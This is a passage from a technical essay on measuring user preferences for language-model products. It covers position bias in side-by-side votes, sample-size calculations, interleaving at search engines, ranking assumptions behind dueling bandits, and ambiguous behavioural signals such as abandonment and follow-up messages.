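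One way to measure position bias is to show people the same pair again in the opposite order and count how many change their minds. This test needs a control group that sees the pairs again in the original order, because some people would change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

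### How many votes an 86% bias costs

Suppose that users who compare two models' answers on their merits prefer model A 55% of the time. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of votes it needs is about

n = 7.84 × v / e²

where e is A's lead over 50%, v is the variance of a single vote, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. A near-even vote has a variance of 0.25. With a lead of 0.05, the team needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 votes.

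Now suppose users take the first answer 86% of the time, as in Copilot Arena. The cost depends on why they do it.

One possibility is that some users always take the first answer and everyone else ignores position. Call the share of always-first users λ. The others take the first answer half the time, because the order is random, so

λ + (1 − λ) / 2 = 0.86

which gives λ = 0.72. These users vote for A exactly when the coin toss puts A first, or half the time. Only the remaining 28% express a preference between the models, and A's overall share becomes

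0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.55 = 0.514

A's lead has fallen from 5 points to 1.4. The team now needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.014² = 10,000 votes, almost 13 times as many.

Fitting a position effect recovers some of this loss. A wins 87.4% of the votes when it comes first (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.55) and 15.4% when it comes second (0.28 × 0.55). The average is still 51.4%, but votes within each order are much more predictable than a coin toss. Their variances are 0.110 and 0.130, for an average of 0.120, so the team needs 7.84 × 0.120 / 0.014², or about 4,800 votes. The fit removes the noise from chance putting one model first more often than the other, but it can't recover the preferences of users who always vote for the first response.

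The other possibility is that everyone compares the answers but feels the same pull towards the first. On the log-odds scale, a 55% preference is worth ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. A pull of 1.83 makes users take the first answer 86% of the time overall. Then:

- With A first, the log-odds are 0.20 + 1.83 = 2.03, so A wins 88.4%.
- With A second, they are 0.20 − 1.83 = −1.63, so A wins 16.4%.

A's average is 52.4%, which is 2.4 points above 50%. The team needs about 3,400 votes if it ignores position and about 1,600 if it fits a position effect. The second approach needs fewer votes because quality has some influence on every vote.

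The same calculation for weaker biases, again with a true preference of 55 to 45, gives these approximate numbers of votes:

| Users take the first answer | Always-first users: position ignored | Always-first users: position fitted | Shared pull: position ignored | Shared pull: position fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1,200 | 1,200 | 850 | 810 |
| 70% | 2,200 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 930 |
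| 80% | 4,900 | 3,100 | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| 86% | 10,000 | 4,800 | 3,400 | 1,600 |

A mild bias therefore does little harm and needs little correction beyond randomizing the order. When the bias is as strong as 86%, a team should include a position term in its model and probably also try to change the interface. For example, it could assign Tab to the lower suggestion for a random group of users and check whether the bias shifts to that suggestion.

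Position bias may also be shrinking the differences between Copilot Arena's scores. The strongest and weakest of its ten models are 0.22 apart, so the strongest should beat the weakest about 55% of the time. If the 86% bias applied equally to that pair, the underlying preference for the strongest would be about 62% if all users were pulled equally toward the first position, and about 70% if some users always chose the first and the rest ignored position. A team that relied on the 55% figure might decide that switching models wasn't worthwhile.

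### Telling always-first users from a shared pull

The overall 86% isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but a team can learn more by generating two answers from the same model with the same settings and showing them in random order. One answer may be better in a given pair, but over many pairs neither position has an advantage in quality, so any preference for the first position is bias. Copilot Arena doesn't include this test because it compares different models.

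The average over equivalent pairs shows how strong the bias is. To learn its cause, the team has to look at individual users. Suppose each user sees ten equivalent pairs. If 72% of users always take the first answer and the rest choose at random, about 72% will choose the first answer all ten times, and most of the others around five times. If every user instead chooses the first answer 86% of the time, only 22% will choose it all ten times (0.86 to the tenth power), and a typical user will choose the second answer once or twice.

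Chi and colleagues recorded user identities and the position of each model, so their existing votes could provide a rougher test of whether some users always choose the first suggestion or all users share a pull toward it. Users averaged about seven votes each. Among users with exactly seven, we would expect about 72% never to have chosen the second suggestion under the first explanation, but only about 35% under the second. These figures are approximate because the suggestions came from different models and weren't equivalent.

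Identifying always-first users also reduces the number of votes needed. If the team could identify all of them from equivalent pairs and drop their votes, it would need 784 votes from the remaining 28% of users, which means collecting about 2,800 votes instead of 4,800. This saving isn't available if the bias is a pull that all users share, because there are then no always-first users to drop.

But carelessness may depend on the occasion rather than the person. If every user takes the first answer without comparing on 72% of occasions, each user's record looks just like a shared pull toward the first answer, but the team still needs 10,000 votes. A team can tell the two apart by using pairs of very unequal answers. Suppose 95% of people who compare two answers prefer one of them, and the team puts that answer second. If users don't compare on 72% of occasions, the better answer wins only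 27% of the time (0.28 × 0.95). With a shared pull, its quality outweighs its position and it wins about 75% of the time. Deliberately showing users bad answers gives them a worse experience, so a team might run this test with paid testers or look for naturally lopsided pairs in its logs.

The same reasoning can be applied to the search data. With the normal and swapped conditions pooled, students clicked the first link in 34 of 36 cases when it was better and in 15 of 24 when it was worse. If all students felt the same pull toward the first link, these figures imply that they would click the first of two equally good links 84% of the time. If some students always clicked the first link, the figure would be about 78%. When the links were equally good, students clicked the first in 20 of 24 cases, or 83%, but 24 cases are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

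Reading times provide further evidence. If 72% of users always take the first suggestion and 86% of all votes go to it, then about five in six of its votes come from people who never compared the two suggestions. These votes should be quicker than votes for the second suggestion, and they shouldn't take longer when the comparison is hard. If all users instead share a tendency to favor the first suggestion, a hard comparison should slow everyone down.

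Copilot Arena's decision times fit the always-first explanation somewhat better. Chi and colleagues measured how similar the two suggestions were, character by character. Users who chose the second suggestion took longer when the two were more alike, as expected if they were looking for the differences, but users who chose the first did not. The gap between 6 and 9 seconds is weaker evidence, since anyone reading from top to bottom reaches the second suggestion later.

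I suspect many programmers fall somewhere in between, taking the first suggestion if it is good enough and reading on only if it isn't. Their votes would depend on the quality of the first suggestion, but rarely on how it compares with the second. Until a team has tested its own users, it is safer to plan around the numbers for users who always take the first suggestion.

A long reading time doesn't guarantee a careful vote. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the responses, but those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two at least twice. Filtering out only the fast votes would therefore keep many votes from people who couldn't decide.

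### Language models as judges

Many teams also use language models to choose between answers, and these judges have position biases too. A team can learn little about its users' position bias from the size of a model's. In *PRISM-X*, for example, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate 530 people, and the imitations showed more position bias than the people did.

The biases also differ widely between models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested whether language models prefer text written by language models, and found that GPT-4 chose the first of two product descriptions about 75% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs from that work. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten, while in another, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time. In the median run, position determined the choice on 40% of the items.

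Every pair in those experiments appeared in both orders, so the bias pulled the results towards 50% without favouring either side. *AI-AI Bias* gives an example that uses the same algebra as for always-first users. If a model automatically picks the first text 80% of the time, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, the measured preference for machine-written text is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%.

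Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges by reversing the order of each pair. On average, the judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and the second position in both orders for 4.2%. Several of the stronger models had almost no overall preference for either position, but a judge with no overall preference can still be sensitive to order. DeepSeek-V3 had an average position score of almost zero, yet changed 22% of its verdicts when the order changed.

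Judging both orders is easy with a model, because it can start afresh each time and doesn't remember its earlier answer. It also allows a correction for each individual pair. Suppose a judge gives a positive score when it prefers the answer in first place. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) splits the scores for answers c and r into two parts:

- content = ½ [score(c first) − score(r first)]
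- order = ½ [score(c first) + score(r first)]

If a positive score favours the first answer, and the judge gives +1.8 with c first and +0.6 with r first, it chose the first answer both times. Averaging the verdicts would give a draw, but the scores show a preference of 0.6 for c based on content, and an order effect of 1.2 towards whichever answer comes first.

That work began with an evaluator that appeared to be 94.9% accurate. The test had always put the human-preferred answer first, and when the order was swapped, the evaluator still chose whichever answer came first in 75.8% of pairs. Its training data had used random order, which balanced the bias across examples but didn't remove it from each score. A pairwise reward model trained on users' votes can have the same fault, so a team should score each pair in both orders and use only the part of the score that depends on content.

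## Working out how many comparisons are needed

A team needs about 784 votes to detect a 55–45 preference between two models, even if every voter compares the answers carefully. A large search engine can collect that many judgments almost immediately. A coding assistant may have to serve several hundred thousand suggestions to collect them, because its users ignore nearly all suggestions. Search engineers have measured how much less data interleaving needs than an A/B test, and a team with a language model product can expect some, but not all, of that saving.

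### Interleaving on three search engines

In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues tested interleaving on two commercial search engines, Yahoo and Bing, and on the search engine of arXiv.org, a site for scientific papers. To check whether a method picks the better ranker, they needed pairs of rankers in which they already knew which was better. On arXiv.org they damaged the usual ranker on purpose, for example by swapping some of its top results with lower ones. This gave them two groups of three rankers, with a known order of quality within each group, for a total of six pairs. On the commercial engines they relied on paid judges' grades to determine which ranker was better.

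The researchers tried team-draft interleaving and balanced interleaving, the older merging method from Joachims's Striver test. Both methods favoured the better ranker in all six pairs of arXiv.org rankers. They also calculated ten ordinary click metrics for each ranker, such as the number of clicks per query, but none consistently tracked ranking quality.

Interleaving needed 10 to 100 times less data than the click metrics, so an experiment that would have taken 100 days could finish in one to ten.

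Chapelle and colleagues further reduced the number of queries needed by learning how much weight to give each kind of click. Suppose a search engine separates lasting clicks, where the user stays on the page, from quick returns, where the user comes straight back. Per query, the better ranker leads by 0.05 on lasting clicks and by 0.01 on quick returns, and each lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. If every click counts equally, the noise from both kinds adds up, and the engineers need about 1,090 queries for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. If a lasting click counts five times as much as a quick return, they need about 750. The weights should come from earlier experiments in which the engineers knew which ranker was better. Otherwise, the weights may favor whichever clicks happen to differ most between two rankers.

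### Savings at Airbnb, Amazon and Netflix

Airbnb cares about bookings more than clicks. Its users travel about twice a year and may search for days before they book, so A/B tests take weeks. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. One test ranker moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the harm to bookings with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic.

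Airbnb's version of team-draft tosses the coin only once per page. If the two rankers propose different listings in a turn, the listings form a competitive pair, and a booking of either one counts for the ranker that proposed that listing. If they propose the same listing, neither gets credit, which removes the noise that ordinary team-draft adds by crediting one of them at random.

Another 29 rankers had gone through both interleaving and A/B tests with little or no change in between. The results had the same direction 82% of the time and a correlation of 0.6. That is good enough to choose candidates for an A/B test, which is how Airbnb uses interleaving, but I wouldn't skip the A/B test because of it.

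*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports a 60-fold gain across ten online experiments. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses 75 pairs of interleaving and A/B tests to convert interleaving results into the effect that an A/B test would measure. In its worked example, interleaving used 1.15% of the A/B test's sample for one metric and 2.24% for another, so the A/B test used about 87 and 45 times as much data. For the first metric, interleaving predicted a fall of 0.32%, give or take 0.11 percentage points. The A/B test measured a fall of 0.15%, which was not distinguishable from zero. For the second metric, the two estimates had opposite signs, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

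Knapik and Sajin (2024), engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, list a gain in sensitivity of about 100 times for Netflix, but they don't give the metric or the kind of change behind it. In five of their own experiments at DoorDash, plain interleaving was between 34 and 109 times as sensitive as an A/B test, and 67 times on average. The gain also varied by metric, and was half as large for click-through rate as for completed checkouts.

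All these multiples are relative to an A/B test on the same product. An A/B test on rare bookings needs an enormous amount of data, so a test that needs one-fiftieth as much can still need a lot.

### Where the saving comes from

Part of the gain comes from having the same person judge both options for the same request. Knapik and Sajin give the example of hunger, which affects how much people order from DoorDash but affects both rankers equally if they share a page. Suppose users could score their satisfaction with any result, and these scores have variance σ². In an A/B test that divides N users evenly, the difference between the two averages has variance 4σ²/N. If all N users score both options, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, where ρ is the correlation between a user's two scores. The paired test therefore needs fewer users by a factor of

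2 / (1 − ρ)

With no correlation, the factor is 2. It rises to 10 at a correlation of 0.8, but reaches 100 only at a correlation of 0.98. Few products could have a correlation that high, so the largest gains probably also have another source.

*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (Iizuka, Morita and Kato, 2023) compares interleaving with A/B testing in a simplified model that leaves out differences between users. In this model, a user clicks a result if they look at it and it is relevant. If the chance of looking doesn't depend on relevance, interleaving is no more efficient than an A/B test. It becomes more efficient when users leave after finding a relevant result, because a relevant result from one ranker then takes away a click that the other would have received.

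In the numerical analysis, the chance that a user looks at a result is 1 / (αr + 1), where r is the relevance of the better ranking on the page and a larger α means that users leave sooner. Suppose half of A's results are relevant and 40% of B's. With α at 1, the difference in clicks between A and B is 1.4 times as large under interleaving as in an A/B test, and interleaving needs about half the data. With α at 100, users leave almost as soon as they find anything, so the two groups in an A/B test click almost equally often. The difference is then 41 times as large under interleaving, which needs less than a thousandth of the data. This advantage is so large mostly because click counts are a poor metric when every user clicks once and leaves.

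A side-by-side choice between two answers keeps both of these advantages, because the same person judges both answers to the same request, and choosing one means not choosing the other.

But a direct comparison can exaggerate a difference. One new ranker at Airbnb gave up a little booking probability to improve a second objective. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, but the ranker clearly lost the interleaved test because its listings looked less attractive next to the old ranker's. Knapik and Sajin compare this with a job offer. Anyone offered a choice of $50,000 or $100,000 takes the larger salary, but some people would accept $50,000 if it were the only offer. Similarly, a chatbot user might vote for a detailed answer over a brief one when they appear side by side, but would have been happy with the brief one if it had appeared alone.

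Another advantage of search engines is that searchers judge most of the results pages they see. In Joachims's Striver test, people clicked something on 69 of 88 queries. Users of language model products ignore most requests for feedback, even when they are shown two answers.

When DoorDash's engineers removed occasions on which the user did nothing or the two rankers hardly differed, the average gain rose from 67 to 384 times. Removing cases where the rankers agree does reduce noise, and a team comparing two models should likewise leave out identical answers. But occasions without any action add nothing to either side's lead and almost nothing to the noise, so dropping them shrinks the sample in the calculation without reducing the traffic needed to collect it. Knapik and Sajin don't report the two effects separately, so some of the increase may only reflect a different way of counting the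 sample.

### What a low vote rate costs

In Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 4.5 million suggestions, or one vote for every 390 suggestions (0.26%). If that total counts both suggestions in each pair, users voted on about 0.5% of the pairs they saw. Either way, 784 votes require about 304,000 suggestions. Collecting 10,000, which a team may need if most users always take the first suggestion, requires about 3.9 million.

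The alternative is an A/B test on something users do without being asked to compare. Suppose a share p of messages gets a certain reaction, and the team wants to detect a relative rise of r. For an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

messages. The factor 15.7 is twice the 7.84 from the formula for votes, because the test compares two groups and each has its own noise. The formula also assumes that the rise is too small to change the variance much.

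Hearts on Meta's chatbot, which appear on about 0.1% of messages, are a realistic case. Han and colleagues measured rises of 9.7% and 28% after training on them. To detect a rise of 9.7%, a team would need about 1.7 million messages in each group, and for 28% about 200,000. The table compares these figures with those for side-by-side choices:

| Test | Difference to detect | Judgments collected | Traffic needed |
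|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice, if users judged as often as Striver's searchers clicked | 55–45 preference | 784 | 1,000 pairs |
| Side-by-side choice at Copilot Arena's vote rate | 55–45 preference | 784 | 304,000 suggestions |
| A/B test on hearts | 9.7% more hearts | about 3,500 | 3.3 million messages |
| A/B test on hearts | 28% more hearts | about 460 | 400,000 messages |

The first two rows differ only in the vote rate, and the second needs about 300 times as much traffic. A low vote rate can therefore cancel out all the traffic that a paired comparison saves. The rows as a whole don't describe equally large improvements, because there is no general way to convert a 55–45 user preference into a number of extra hearts.

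The A/B test requires almost nothing extra from users or the company, because users would have sent those messages anyway and the company generates one answer per message instead of two. A company with hundreds of millions of users may find it easier to use three million messages than to interrupt users a few thousand times. A company with few users usually can't run the A/B test on hearts.

These calculations treat every message as independent, but some people attach hearts freely and others never do. If each user contributes m messages and the correlation between messages from the same user is c, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the 1.7 million messages per group to about 3.2 million. The same correction applies to votes. Copilot Arena's users averaged seven votes each, so with the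 same correlation a team would need about 30% more votes.

A test needs far fewer messages when the behaviour it measures is more common. If half of all messages showed the behaviour, detecting a 9.7% rise would take about 1,700 messages per group instead of 1.7 million. This is a strong reason to use signals such as kept edits and follow-up messages, provided the team can work out what they mean.

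### Spreading votes over several models

Many teams compare more than two models. Copilot Arena compared ten, which form 45 possible pairs, and collected an average of only 258 votes per pair. Using 258 votes from a single pair, the chance of detecting a preference reaches 80% only if one model wins at least 58.7% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model improves on this by using indirect evidence. If A does well against C and B does badly against C, there is reason to expect A to beat B. When M closely matched models share the votes evenly, the indirect evidence makes each comparison as precise as if the pair had M/2 times as many direct votes. For ten models the factor is five, so 258 votes per pair give the precision of about 1,290, and the smallest preference a team could reliably detect falls to about 53.9%. If the team only wanted to compare two of the models, it could put all 11,604 votes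 on that pair and detect a preference as small as 51.3%.

The fivefold gain depends on the assumption that one score per model accurately predicts every matchup. Algorithms for choosing which pairs to show also rely on such assumptions, though often weaker ones.

### The ordering assumption behind dueling bandits

A bandit algorithm chooses which option to try next based on the results so far. A dueling bandit compares two options at each step, and its only feedback is which one won. Search researchers developed dueling bandits to find the best of many rankers without sending much traffic to bad ones.

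Many of them rely on strong stochastic transitivity. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) defines it for three options. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The common assumptions then make different demands on A against C:

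- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to win at least 50% of the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 60%.
- The Bradley-Terry model requires exactly 64.7%.

The strong version lets an algorithm drop bad options quickly. If the best model beats a mediocre one 60–40, it must beat an even worse one by at least that margin, and about 200 votes are enough to show that it is better. Under the weak version, the best model might beat the worst only 51–49, and the algorithm would need almost 20,000 votes to show the same thing.

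In search, Bi, Li and colleagues checked the weak version at Amazon by interleaving all 45 pairs of ten rankers. The significant results never formed a cycle and separated the rankers into five levels. They estimated that A/B tests would have taken more than three times as long and needed 2.5 times the traffic.

Finding no violation is weak evidence, though, especially since each of Amazon's 45 comparisons had to pass a very strict significance threshold before it counted. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that weak transitivity fails, and measures how far the observed votes are from the nearest set of preferences that violates it. If this distance exceeds 4.23, the votes are evidence for transitivity at the 5% level. Suppose A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40 and A beats C 65–35, with 100 votes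 on each pair. The distance is 8.1, well above the threshold. With the same percentages and 50 votes per pair, it is 4.0, just below the threshold. Toyoda has tried the method only on simulated votes and leaves a test of strong transitivity for future work.

### What human votes on language models show

Fitting a standard ranking model to chatbot votes can't test strong stochastic transitivity, because the usual models satisfy it by construction. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, instead tested the stricter Bradley-Terry rule on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena. They expected it to fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths and quirks, so a voter decides on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more often than its score implies. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive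 votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

The researchers added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = k × (s(A) − s(B))

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for the rest. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. In a smaller set of newer votes, the corresponding estimates were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ significantly from 1, though the evidence for each one separately is weak. The estimate of 1.37 for versions falls to 1.21 if the analysis keeps every tie instead of dropping them all.

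The effect occurs because whatever two answers have in common cancels out of the comparison, which is also what gives a paired test its advantage. It also implies that strong stochastic transitivity can fail. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, with scores that predict A will win 55% of the time, and C is an unrelated model as strong as B. With a multiplier of 1.37, A beats B about 57% of the time. Since B and C are level, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 57% of the time, but the fitted model gives only 55%. An algorithm that assumed transitivity would plan for about 420 decisive votes between A and C when it needed 784.

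This violation is small and inferred from a fitted model, so it doesn't rule out using dueling bandits on language models. The leaderboard order barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues added the correction. More flexible models that allow cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) predicted new votes hardly any better. Based on these votes, a team has little reason to worry about cycles, but some reason to distrust the exact size of a predicted lead.

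The finding matters most to a company that is about to replace one version of a model with the next. Two versions of one model take fewer votes to separate than two unrelated models, even though they tie more often (44% of votes against 35%), because their decisive votes are more lopsided. If the leaderboard scores predict a 55–45 split, a team needs about 750 votes, counting ties, to separate two versions and about 1,200 to separate two unrelated models. The company should compare the new version with the old one directly, since the difference between their leaderboard scores probably understates how often users will prefer the better one.

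### Choosing the next pair

Arena's public website already chooses pairs actively. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform decides which two models a visitor sees and changes its sampling weights as models come and go. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents the site's algorithm for sampling models efficiently. Unequal sampling helps because each additional vote on a pair adds less precision than the last. Another 100 votes reduce the standard error of a pair's win rate from about 5 percentage points to 3.5 if the pair already has 100 votes, but only from 1.6 to 1.5 if it has 1,000. A new model should therefore get more than an equal share of votes at first.

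The team can save many more votes if it only wants to find the best model. Suppose it has ten candidates. Comparing the best one with each of the other nine takes 9 × 784 = 7,056 votes to detect a 55–45 preference in every case. Spreading the votes evenly over all 45 pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model takes the same number, because indirect evidence from other pairs makes up for having fewer votes on each pair. Showing fewer pairs therefore saves no votes as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds.

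Active choice saves votes by dropping bad candidates early. If six of the nine lose 65–35, the team can drop each of them after about 87 votes. If the other three lose 55–45, they still need 784 each, for a total of about 2,900 votes instead of 7,056. This figure is somewhat optimistic, since the team doesn't know at the start which candidate is best or how far behind the others are. The team also has to check the results repeatedly. Stopping as soon as a lead looks significant produces too many false winners, and a valid stopping rule requires more votes. If the ten candidates are all nearly equal, as successive versions of a mature product often are, active choice saves few votes.

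A team should also ask whether a claimed reduction in comparisons was measured with people or simulated voters. If a simulation draws its votes from a Bradley-Terry model, strong stochastic transitivity holds automatically, so the simulation can't test what happens when that assumption fails. Simulated voters also tend to answer every question, whereas Copilot Arena's users ignored more than 99% of what they saw. Replaying old human votes is more realistic, but it still leaves out the people who didn't vote.

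When a platform compares some pairs of models more often than others, raw win rates become misleading because models can face opponents of different strength, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against weak opponents, while model B wins 50% against strong ones. If B's opponents are 0.9 points stronger on the Bradley-Terry scale than A's, B would beat A about 62% of the time. A team that chooses pairs actively therefore has to report fitted scores, which rely on the assumption that a single score describes each model's strength. That assumption fails for closely related models.

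Bi, Li and colleagues decided against dueling bandits at Amazon partly because the algorithms need many rounds. In each round, the company has to reallocate traffic automatically and prevent what users saw in earlier rounds from affecting the new one. Bandits also aim to minimise regret, the total loss from showing users inferior options, which was hard to express in business terms. Amazon wanted several good candidates for a follow-up A/B test, and a fixed set of interleaved pairs was enough to find them.

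## Using behaviour as a signal when there are no clicks

Most chatbot users never rate an answer, but they all do something after receiving one, even if they only close the window. Search engineers logged plenty of this behaviour and learned to distrust any single kind as a signal, because satisfied and frustrated users could take the same action.

### Searches that end without a click

Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" into a search engine can read the exchange rate off the results page and leave satisfied. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) used the term "good abandonment" for cases like this, where the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search. Search engineers had long counted queries without a click as failures.

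Li and colleagues sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs in the US, Japan and China. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The researchers couldn't ask the users, so they judged from each query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could have answered "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", but not "free ringtones", because that user wanted a download. In the US, they judged that 54.8% of the abandoned queries from phones and 31.8% of those from PCs could have been answered this way, including doubtful cases.

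These are upper bounds, since the page the user saw may not have contained the answer. Li and colleagues looked at Google's actual pages and found that they had clearly or possibly met the need for about 70% of the qualifying phone queries and 56% of the qualifying PC queries, averaged over the three countries. Both good abandonment and abandonment by dissatisfied users were therefore common.

Counting every abandoned search as a failure can lead a team to reject its own improvements. Suppose engineers rewrite the summaries under the links so that more people find the answer without clicking. Clicks fall, abandonment rises, and an A/B test favours the old summaries. Interleaving has the same weakness, because a ranker gets no credit for a result whose summary already answered the question. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues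 (2016) therefore worked on building good abandonment, where users leave satisfied without clicking, into the metrics.

Doing that requires a way to tell the two kinds apart. In 2016, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to do this from how people handled their phones, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*. Sixty participants did quick tasks, such as finding a celebrity's hair colour, and rated their satisfaction after each one. The researchers also paid crowd workers to judge 3,895 abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs.

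Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. A person can spend the same 20 seconds reading a good answer or failing to find one. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied, but the correlations were only −0.08 among the participants and −0.14 in the crowd workers' judgments.

Williams and colleagues also estimated how long people spent reading each answer by multiplying the time it was visible by the share of the screen it filled. An answer that fills half the screen for 8 seconds and then a fifth of it for 5 seconds gets 4 + 1 = 5 seconds of reading time. Using gestures and reading times like these, their classifier distinguished good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy, significantly better than with query and session information alone. That is useful for estimating how many of a million searches without clicks went well,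 but one in four individual classifications is wrong.

### Time on the clicked page

A click shows that a link looked promising, but not that the page helped. The usual check is how long the user stays on the page. Someone who returns to the results after five seconds probably didn't find what they wanted. Fox and colleagues linked time on the page to satisfaction in a 2005 study, *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, and search researchers commonly treat a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign of a good click.

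A fixed time threshold makes predictable mistakes, because a user can read a shop's opening hours in five seconds but spend minutes on a badly organised page. Williams and colleagues mention later work showing that how long satisfied and dissatisfied users stay on a page depends on its topic and complexity.

The time from a query to the last click is ambiguous, as is the number of clicks. Ten minutes of clicking may mean that the user found several interesting pages or spent a long time looking for one useful page. Such ambiguities help explain why none of Chapelle and colleagues' ten click metrics consistently tracked ranking quality.

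Time on a page is harder to interpret when the search engine shows an AI overview, a generated summary above the links. A long visit to a linked page may mean that the overview left something out, or that it was good enough to make the user curious about a related topic. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested how well behaviour predicts satisfaction with these overviews. They used 6,589 queries from a commercial search engine, where a pop-up asked users to rate the overview out of five, and 554 queries from a laboratory study with 31 participants.

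On the commercial data, a rule based on viewing and visit times had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the researchers' method. In their method, a language model receives the query, the overview, a list of the user's actions, and the text of the linked pages that the user saw or opened. It first interprets each action separately and marks it as a good, bad or neutral sign, then predicts the rating. The researchers trained it on both steps, rewarding it for predicting ratings accurately and for interpreting the most influential actions as a stronger model did.

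One user in the commercial data searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the method without training on individual actions interpreted the long viewing time as a sign of a comprehensive answer and the new search as a sign of an unmet need. The full version's output indicated that the overview might be too long and interpreted the new search as a sign that the user had adopted the recommended layout. The user had in fact ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

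The method performs less well overall than this case suggests. Over the whole test set, the full version identified at least one of the user's stated reasons for only half of the queries, compared with 40% for the simpler version. Conventional statistical models trained on the same ratings also reached a correlation of 0.41, so the step-by-step interpretation accounts for less than half of the improvement over the rule.

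The behaviour does add information. When Wang and colleagues removed it from an untrained version of their method, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on the commercial data and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory. But even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the average prediction was off by 1.1 points on a five-point scale. A team could use such predictions to compare averages over many thousands of queries, but not to decide whether a particular user was happy. The training ratings also came only from people who answered the pop-up, and those who ignored it may behave differently.

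### The same ambiguity in chat

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a rental contract, reads the answer and sends another message. The message might be "Thanks, and what if I move out early?" or "That's not what the clause says." Both are one more message in the log. Other chat behaviours are just as ambiguous:

| Behaviour | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad | Check |
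|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a click | The results page contained the answer | No result looked useful | Whether the page contained the answer |
| Long visit to a clicked page | The page was useful | The answer was hard to find there | Whether the user then repeats the search |
| Long time to the last click | The user kept finding useful pages | The user was still looking for one | Whether later queries repeat the first request |
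| Another message | The user builds on the answer | The user corrects it or asks again | What the message says |
| Copied passage | The user puts it to work | The user checks it elsewhere, or quotes a mistake back | Whether the passage survives in the user's document or returns in the next message |
| Regenerated answer | The user wants more options, such as names for a cat | The first answer was wrong | Which version the user continues from |
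| Silence | The user has what they need | The user gave up | A short question to a random sample of users |
| Thumbs-up | The answer helped | The user is being polite at the end of a chat | Votes at the same point in other chats |
| Long time on an answer | The user reads with interest | The user struggles to follow | Reading times for answers of similar length |

Collecting more data doesn't show whether a follow-up message builds on an answer or corrects it. Suppose users send another message after 30% of each model's answers. For model A, two-thirds of these messages build on the answer and one-third correct it, while for model B the proportions are reversed. Users correct B twice as often as A, yet an A/B test on the number of messages shows a tie, and ten times as much traffic would only make that estimate more precise. Randomising the order of the answers corrects for position bias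 but doesn't resolve this ambiguity either.

Asking a random sample of users is the most general check in the table, because it works for every behaviour. A team could ask one in a thousand users who stopped replying whether they got what they needed, and use the answers to learn when silence indicates success. Some users will ignore the question, so the team has to record who answered as well as what they said.

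When a participant in their laboratory study was satisfied with a task, Williams and colleagues labelled the last query a success and every earlier one a failure. This rule suits someone looking up one fact, but it can fail in chat. If a user spent a pleasant hour planning a holiday with a chatbot, the rule would count every answer except the last as bad.

### Learning from what users write next

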